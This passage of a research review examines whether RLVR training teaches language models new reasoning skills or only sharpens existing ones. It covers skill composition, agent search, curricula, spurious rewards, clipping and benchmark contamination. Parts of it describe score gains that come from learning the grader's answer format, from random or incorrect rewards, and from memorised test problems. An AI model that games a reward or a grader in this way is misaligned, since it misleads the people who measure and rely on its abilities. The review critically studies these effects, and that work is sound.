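Even without RLVR training, Qwen2.5-7B notices errors and starts again, as its answer to the ownership problem shows. Reinforcement learning may therefore not have created the similar habits seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which frequently checks its work and changes approach. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use such habits.

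The researchers began with the internal activity of models trained to reason at length. They used a small neural network to sort the sentences in each model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, which can correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the base model's internal activity to make it perform that operation.

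Finally, they built a hybrid that generates text with the base model's parameters. Wherever the base model and the trained model disagree about the next token, the software uses the trained model's activity to determine which category applies, then adds the matching vector. If the base model scores 40%, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid recovers 75% of the gap.

Across three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained with reinforcement learning, while steering only 5–12% of tokens. The average for four distilled models was 11%, with almost no recovery for the two smallest and 15–20% for the two largest. QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, showed about 20% recovery. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models when to use operations they already have, whereas distillation teaches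 them new ones.

The contrast fits the pass@k results well and comes from a different kind of evidence. Its weakness is that the researchers fitted the steering vectors to predict what the trained model would write next, so the vectors may carry some of that model's knowledge into the hybrid, though there are too few of them to contain whole solutions. The hybrid also has to run the trained model to get the timing, and good timing may be a large part of reasoning ability.

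Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal changes during training. They planted arithmetic errors in solutions by OLMo-2-1B and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity at 13 checkpoints. For one type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for two other types were equally stable. A similar classifier could tell early checkpoints from late ones using activity at the final answer, where it scored 0.93, but could barely do so using activity during the reasoning.

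This is modest support for sharpening. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the experiment would miss any earlier change. Recognising a planted error is also a narrower skill than solving a problem. Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose slightly instead of falling, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three problems out of 128.

### How far the claim extends

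Yue and colleagues answer "No, we're not making such a strong claim" when asked whether their paper claims that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model. They don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the outcome. The paper's conclusion is also limited to current RLVR methods, although readers could easily mistake its statement that trained models are "bounded" by their base models for a general law. Their evidence shows that solutions outside the base model's reach were rare in the training runs they examined.

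The conference talk reports that the conclusion still holds in a preliminary check of a stronger model, Magistral-medium, which was trained purely with RLVR and which the talk describes as near the frontier. Sharpening may also depend on earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that it occurs when supervised training has already included solutions to the same questions, because the model then has little left to discover through reinforcement learning.

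Yue and colleagues suggest several ways to overcome this limit. Training could continue to scale up, with varied problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that the model can combine simpler skills into harder ones. Better exploration could build on promising earlier attempts instead of sampling each response from scratch, and rewards for intermediate steps could guide a policy that has not yet completed a solution. They also propose that models work with tools and environments over many turns. Unlike single-turn training on a fixed set of problems, this can give a model information that its own parameters didn't supply, such as the result of an experiment it runs.

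## The view that training builds new ability

Researchers who think RLVR builds new ability usually mean that it teaches a model to combine skills it already has. For example, a model may be able to look up who directed a film and look up a person's nationality, but fail when asked for the nationality of a film's director. If training teaches it to use the result of the first search in the second, it can answer a class of questions it couldn't answer before, although neither search is new. These researchers accept that a policy learns only from its own responses and that pretraining supplies the raw material, but they think a new combination of existing skills can be a new ability.

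Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before by systematically combining abilities it already has. The idea comes from the psychologist John Anderson, who argued in 1982 that people acquire cognitive skills by composing simpler ones. By this definition, a model that can solve new problems in this way has gained a skill, even if the base model was already likely to produce every sentence of the trained model's reasoning, as Yue and colleagues found.

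### How small gains multiply

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right 0.3^5 = 0.24% of the time, or about once in 410 attempts. If training triples the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 0.9^5 = 59% of the time, which is 243 times as often as before.

| Steps in the problem | Each step right 30% of the time | 70% | 90% |
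|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | 35% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, base their argument on this arithmetic. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails 128 times in a row, and as reliably solvable if it succeeds at least once in eight attempts on average. At 70% per step, the five-step problem counts as reliably solvable. They argue that both sides describe the same training correctly, because RLVR sharpens the individual steps, which enables the model to solve problems that the base model practically never solved.

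The five-step example supports this view less than it seems to, because a test with enough attempts would show the base model solving the problem. With a success rate of 0.24%, the model has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The argument is much stronger for long chains, because at ten steps the base model would need about 170,000 attempts on average for one success, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

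Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four algebraic systems they invented so that models couldn't have seen them in pretraining, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps of GRPO on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual operations, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some problems, including some with a single operation, because the objective rewards average performance even if particular skills decline.

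### Teaching a model to combine functions

Multiplying success rates assumes that a model that can do each step will also attempt them in sequence. Yuan and colleagues tested a model that usually didn't do so at first. They wrote 25 functions that transform text and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab". Another puts quotation marks around each letter. Applying the first and then the second to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», so the model has to apply the functions in the right order as well as know what each one does.

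Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers prompted it with each definition, kept its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the definitions removed. From then on, its prompts contained only the functions' names. In the second stage, the researchers trained separate copies on either single functions or pairs, rewarding only correct outputs. They split the functions into two sets and tested each copy on combinations from the set it hadn't trained on in this stage.

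The control was a copy of the model trained on the same pairs with rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method in which the model samples responses and then imitates the correct ones. Unlike GRPO, which makes wrong responses less probable, rejection fine-tuning only discards them.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
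| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised more than two.

The model trained on single functions reached about 90% on single functions. If combining functions required only getting each one right, it should have scored about 81% on two functions and 73% on three. It scored far lower, which suggests that it lacked a separate skill for combining them. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because intermediate strings can be longer and odder than ordinary inputs, but the model's errors also suggest a missing skill. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify responses to three-function problems, and more than half of this model's responses ignored the combination, for instance by working out only one function.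 After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes within a single function.

The results for repeated sampling also differ from those of Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of samples grew, as in their mathematics tests. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new ability because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so training gave the policy little incentive to learn anything else.

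Defenders of the sharpening view can point out that the starting model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so it could sometimes combine functions. Training on pairs must also have begun from some successful pairs. But reinforcing this rare behavior on short problems improved performance on longer ones that never appeared in training, which simple reweighting of known solutions wouldn't predict.

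### Carrying the skill to other tasks

If the model had learned a general skill for combining steps, it should also do better on an unrelated task. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and included no Countdown problems in reinforcement learning. A model that had learned both the text functions and basic Countdown through supervised training solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single text functions raised this to about 20%, while training on a mix of single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. A model with the same practice in combining functions but no supervised Countdown training failed completely, so the skill transferred only when the model already had the basic skills for the new task.

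The gain shrank quickly as puzzles grew. With four numbers, the best model solved about 6%, while the others stayed near zero.

Generalization is also uneven when researchers train models on Countdown itself. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes they hadn't seen. They mastered balanced shapes first, such as (a + b) × (c − d), where the two halves are separate small problems. Solutions that nest each calculation inside the right-hand side of the previous one, such as a − (b − (c − d)), stayed fragile even at the same depth. The number of steps therefore doesn't fully explain how hard a combination is.

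*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary training problems. It joins two existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. On test problems with three parts, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69% after training on joined pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58% and 78%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they show greater reliability on longer problems but not whether the models given ordinary reinforcement learning could have solved the same problems with many more samples.

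### Agents that search for information

An agent can obtain facts that its parameters don't contain, and those facts can determine its next step. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that pass@k misses this because it doesn't account for how many rounds of interaction the agent gets in each attempt. They define pass@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds within T rounds of interaction with the environment, and they estimate it in the same way as pass@k. At T = 0 the agent can't use tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k. For the question about the film director's nationality, one search isn't enough, because the agent needs the director's name before it can write the second query. More attempts at T = 1 would help only if the agent guessed or remembered the missing fact.

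The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require information from two paragraphs. Half of the questions compare two things, so the agent can search for each independently. For the other half, the agent needs the result of one search to write the next query. The researchers trained one copy of the model with GRPO, using a reward for the exact answer. They trained another to imitate expert search sequences for the same questions, and they built those sequences from the dataset's annotations. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds per attempt.

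| Task | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On dependent searches, reinforcement learning widened the set of solvable problems, while supervised training added three problems to that set and removed seven. The agent trained with reinforcement learning performed about as well as the starting model at the smallest numbers of attempts and better as the number grew. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in mathematics.

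But the counts are small. If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five gains and one loss would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence comparing the two training methods is stronger. Reinforcement learning solved nine dependent-search problems that supervised training missed, and missed only one that supervised training solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues say that the expansion is specific to dependent searches, but the gains and losses against the starting model were the same for independent searches. In this table, the harm from imitation distinguishes dependent searches from independent ones.

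A model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the five gained problems. Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also partly supports the opposing view. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the agent favour whichever of its existing search strategies more often led to a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it found, and little from what it searched for.

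### Training for longer

Some researchers argue that ordinary RLVR runs stop too soon. Their main example is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), which claims that longer training expands a model's reasoning boundaries. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Early in training, the policy exploits solutions that already earn rewards, which can narrow the range of problems it solves. With prolonged training it explores more, and the range can widen. If this is right, studies of short and long runs could reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

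GRPO makes such a change of phase plausible, because harder problems contribute more of the updates once the policy always solves the easy ones. But the account holds only if the policy keeps enough variety to find solutions to those harder problems, and much RLVR training reduces that variety.

In the independent comparison by Wu and colleagues, ProRL lost the ability to solve far more problems than it gained overall, but it still did better than its starting model on some puzzles. Long training may therefore have expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks and reduced it on others.

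### Problems that no sample solves

Longer training can't help with a problem for which every response fails, because GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this with a small amount of outside help. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times. The researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took, and put those with no success in a group of their own.
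2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems. Some of these took the model more than 32 attempts, and at least half were ones it never solved. The model trains on these solutions through supervised fine-tuning.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen from the sorted groups, wide enough to include many that it sometimes solves.

After each round, the researchers sort the problems again, since the model may now be able to solve some that it couldn't before. Three rounds used between 60 and 103 teacher solutions per model.

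The help only needs to raise the model's success rate on a problem enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. With groups of eight responses, an increase from 0.1% to 1% raises the chance that a group contains a correct response from 0.8% to 7.7%.

Cai and colleagues compared this curriculum with ordinary RLVR on five models, training on problems from DAPO-Math-17K and testing on three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average change in pass@256 from the starting model, calculated from their published scores.

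| Starting model | Ordinary RLVR (points) | Curriculum (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

The curriculum raised pass@256 for every model. Ordinary RLVR barely changed the average because a large gain for one model offset a large loss for another, so the small average change doesn't show that RLVR has little effect on coverage.

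Some of the baselines are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. A limit on response length may have cut off its reasoning, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner. Two of the three benchmarks also have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

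The new ability may also have come partly from the teacher's solutions, which are a form of distillation, even if a few dozen per round is far less than distillation normally uses. Cai and colleagues didn't test a model that received the solutions without the reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The experiment shows that RLVR can extend what a model can do when something else supplies the first successes, but not that RLVR can find those successes alone.

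### Whether composition needs a seed

Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions without supervised examples of combinations. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) obtained a different result in *Select and Improve*. They used arithmetic on 11 numbers, where sums and products wrap around as on a clock, and gave each number an arbitrary label. In some problems the model is given a starting number and must find the result of several operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number.

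Both kinds of problem can be solved forwards, by applying the operations in order, or backwards, by undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning is easier when the start is known, and backward reasoning is easier when the result is known. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one method or both on problems with two to five operations, then ran GRPO. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

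| Methods taught | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 operations | After training on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that started with both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. The forward-only model never learned backward reasoning. When asked for the starting number, it was right 10.7% of the time before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, little better than guessing among 11 elements. Reinforcement learning made a method the model already had work on longer problems, but only if the training problems were harder than the supervised examples. The backward-only model's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to its method.

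Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained several problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five if the supervised examples included chains of two. It brought no improvement if they included only separate problems, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

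| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Combinations in the supervised examples | None | None in one version, chains of two in the other |
| Problems in reinforcement learning | Two functions | Three to five parts, each with one or two operations |
| Result without supervised combinations | Large gain | No gain |

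The most likely explanation is the size of the first step. Yuan and colleagues started with the shortest possible combination, which their model sometimes got right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three parts, where a model that had never practised chaining would rarely succeed. It would still earn some rewards by chance, because a guess among 11 elements is right 9% of the time and about half of all groups of eight guesses include a correct one, but these rewards would mostly reinforce lucky guesses. Guessing the exact output of two text functions almost never works, so Yuan and colleagues' rewards were a much better sign of correct reasoning.

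Other differences could matter too. The smaller model had less than a fifth as many parameters, and the researchers updated it through LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They had also trained it on its 2,048 supervised examples up to 20 times, which may have made it treat each prompt as a single problem by habit. Llama had surely seen nested function calls in code during pretraining, so "no combinations" describes only its supervised examples.

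One experiment could settle much of this by training Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, without supervised chains, first on chains of two and then on longer ones. If the model learned both, the difference between the studies would come from the difficulty of the first training problems. If it still failed, the supervised chains would more likely be necessary.

### Practising parts or wholes

Most of the evidence suggests that practice on separate skills, though easier to check, is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of generalization in mathematics, models trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports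 that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not teach a model to combine them. It recommends including checkable multi-step tasks in the training data.

Wang and colleagues' models are the exception, since they improved on longer problems after practising only single steps. Those problems repeat one kind of operation, so a model that can already work through an expression from left to right may only need to do each step more accurately. Yuan and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to recall a different hidden function at each step and pass the result to the next. A model probably needs to practise whole problems only if it can't already connect the steps.

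*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a theoretical account of the same idea, treating a chain of thought as the product of a series of hidden choices among reusable modules. Supervised training tends to confine a model to the sequences it has seen, while reinforcement learning rewards new sequences of familiar modules. On this account, improvement on unfamiliar tasks comes mainly from recombination, which implies that the model must already have the modules.

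### What the base model has to know

In most studies, researchers can't tell exactly what a base model knew before RLVR, because nobody outside the developer has a full record of its pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. They used software to control the number of operations in each problem and its setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps and final answer were both right, which rules out lucky guesses.

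In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies then trained with GRPO on problems of different lengths.

- On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the training problems. This is sharpening.
- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, and on problems with 15 to 20, which it almost never could, training on the 11–14 range raised pass@128. The gains reached 42% in the best case.
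- Training problems that were too easy or too hard didn't produce the same reliable gains.

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their own experiments. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that report new skills mostly use tasks that pretraining barely covered. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but can solve within many attempts, and to update the selection as the model improves. This approach is similar to the curriculum of Cai and colleagues but does not use a teacher.

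A second experiment varied the share of pretraining data that came from an unusual setting, using only that setting's simplest problems, which had two operations. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations, far more than in the pretraining examples from that setting.

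Developers can also prepare the model between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In this stage, called mid-training, the model continues to predict text, but on data closer to the problems it will meet in reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Developers may therefore gain more from using some of their compute for mid-training than from using it for a longer RLVR run.

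## The view that much of the reported gain is not reasoning

For many published results, sceptics doubt that a higher score after RLVR is a sign of better reasoning, an assumption of both the sharpening view and the new-ability view. A score can also rise because the model learns to put its answer in the place the grader checks, because it recalls test problems from pretraining, or because the researchers tested the starting model under conditions that lowered its score. If these causes explain the gains, a reward with no information about correctness might produce much of the same improvement.

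### Training on worthless rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried such rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. They ran GRPO for 300 steps with each reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
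|---|---|---|
| Verified | its answer is correct | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss succeeds | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer box with something in it | +13.8 |

The random reward produced 74% of the gain that the verified reward produced. The starting model's accuracy can't explain this directly. If most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO makes the unrewarded ones less likely.

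The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with the incorrect and format rewards, but the OLMo2 models improved significantly only with verified rewards. Spurious rewards had little effect on the Llama models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that use very little supervision, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models and often failed on others. Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, so this dependence on the model is a problem for much of the literature.

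### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before RLVR, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of these responses and 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to 59.5%, which accounts for about half of the measured gain.

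The researchers also changed the habit directly. When they made the untrained model begin its responses with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when responses with Python could no longer earn it. But the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so other habits must matter too. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition is one of them.

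With verified rewards, code use rose at first, then declined as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. Verified rewards also worked when responses containing Python earned no reward. The runs with verified and random rewards may therefore have reached similar scores in different ways, so the 7.7-point difference between them is a poor estimate of what the model learned from the verified reward.

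### How clipping turns noise into a direction

A random reward pushes a token's probability up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. With clipping, they can fail to cancel when training makes several updates from one round of sampling. The probability ratio is usually limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping blocks pushes that would move the ratio further outside this range but allows pushes back towards it. The average push is therefore upward below 0.8, downward above 1.2 and zero in between.

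A token whose probability started at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can drift past either limit, so the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. If a token started above about 0.83, for example at 0.9, its upper limit is above 1 and can't be reached, so only the upward correction can ever apply. Over many updates, the policy assigns more probability to what it was already very likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code.

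When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, or made only one update per round so that the ratio stayed at 1, random rewards gave no robust gain in 650 steps, though some individual runs without clipping still improved by chance. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they present clipping as their main explanation and say such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) agrees that clipping makes the policy more deterministic under spurious rewards, but finds that this isn't enough to improve performance. It proposes that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

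In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the responses alone could explain the gains. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs on generated arithmetic word problems, training on the earlier checkpoint's responses improved the later checkpoint by 4.5 points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. Training on the later checkpoint's responses improved the later checkpoint by 13.7 points and the earlier one by 2.9. The number of wrong responses rewarded by luck was the same for both models in each comparison, so something about the starting model must also matter.

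In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run exceeded 23%. A model can therefore improve greatly at arithmetic without seeing any arithmetic problems during RLVR. This suggests that the training brings out a way of responding that the model already has, though picking the best of 32 runs by test score exaggerates the typical effect.

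The mid-training data included task-focused material, which may have supplied that way of responding. The effect of training on random rewards also varied widely across 12 mid-training checkpoints, from an average loss of 11.8 points to an average gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such gains in OLMo2. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial, such as more reliably generating answers the model could already produce.

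### Test problems in the pretraining data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation for the results on MATH-500. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
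|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen was probably trained on web pages that reproduce the benchmark problems with their solutions. Guesswork can't plausibly explain such a difference, especially since the difference disappears on problems published after the Qwen2.5 models were released.

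The spurious-reward results fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues measured gains of about 10 points from the format, incorrect and random rewards, compared with 15.3 from the verified reward. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the verified reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

To test the explanation further, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 more, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. Many answers have long decimal expansions, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be positive. They used a graded reward instead:

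reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model writes 200.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and almost nothing for the relative error, and earns about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended above the starting model's best reward in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most marginal gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, is the main reason for the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500.

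The leak is well supported, but its role in those gains is less certain. Long decimal arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition mathematics, as well as being new to the model, so Qwen's habits may be less useful for it. Mao and colleagues got gains from random rewards on generated problems, so the effect doesn't require contamination. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar benchmark questions change, which recall of a stored answer can't explain. But when they rewrote the questions as different stories, the model stopped using code, so it may have memorised how to treat certain kinds of question as well as some of the answers.

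*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieval. This would explain why the model scored so low before training if it had already stored the answers. Part of the explanation may be simpler, because the starting score also depends on the prompt.

### Baselines that are too low

Developers often wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed layout for dialogue. Base models haven't been tuned to this layout, and Wu and colleagues found that it substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RLVR only restored the score it could reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page accompanying the work by Shao and colleagues, reports that irrelevant placeholder text raised the model's MATH-500 score before RLVR by 19.4% over the default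 prompt, close to the gain from random rewards.

Answer format can matter as much. A strict grader marks a correct answer wrong if it is outside the box, and RLVR soon teaches the model to use the box. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method for extracting answers can alone shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to about 72% on MATH-500 despite heavily corrupted rewards. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before RLVR, so more than half of that rise may be performance that a different evaluation setup would have measured at the start. Learning the required format makes a model more useful, but not necessarily better at mathematics.

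Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this problem in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores reported for the starting models with Alibaba's official figures and with the standardised evaluations in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). In most of the papers, the starting scores were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Researchers could have obtained the same gains by fixing the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit or the answer extraction. Some of the official figures were measured with worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

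### Thirty problems and one run

Scores on small benchmarks such as AIME, which has 30 problems a year, are noisy. Suppose two equally good models always solve the same ten problems, never solve another ten, and solve each of the rest half the time. With one attempt per problem, their scores differ by at least 10 percentage points about 26% of the time. Averaging over 16 attempts cuts the standard deviation of each score from 5.3 points to 1.3, but the test still covers only 30 problems.

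More attempts also can't remove differences between training runs. Mao and colleagues trained the same OLMo-2 checkpoint four times with verified rewards, changing only the random seed, and final scores ranged from 61.5% to 90.5%. With random rewards, four of eight runs from the later checkpoint scored between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the average gain. If a paper reports only one run per method, the seed could determine which method appears better.

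### What survives the criticism

The sceptical case is strongest against modest gains in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC or AIME 2024. It doesn't extend to all RLVR, because verified rewards clearly beat random ones where test problems are unlikely to have leaked into the training data. When applied to OLMo-2 at the end of its pretraining, verified rewards raised accuracy on generated word problems by an average of 79.5 points from a starting accuracy of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results support the same conclusion, although 16 attempts is a weak test of what the starting model could do.

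Gains also appear in other model families. OLMo2 improved on MATH-500 with verified rewards but not with spurious ones. Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama model on invented text functions, which it couldn't have memorised beforehand, and it learned to combine more functions than it had practised. Zhang, Neubig and Yue generated all the pretraining data for their experiments themselves. Some of these gains may still come from learning to use an existing skill reliably, but neither leaked answers nor a badly chosen prompt can easily explain them.

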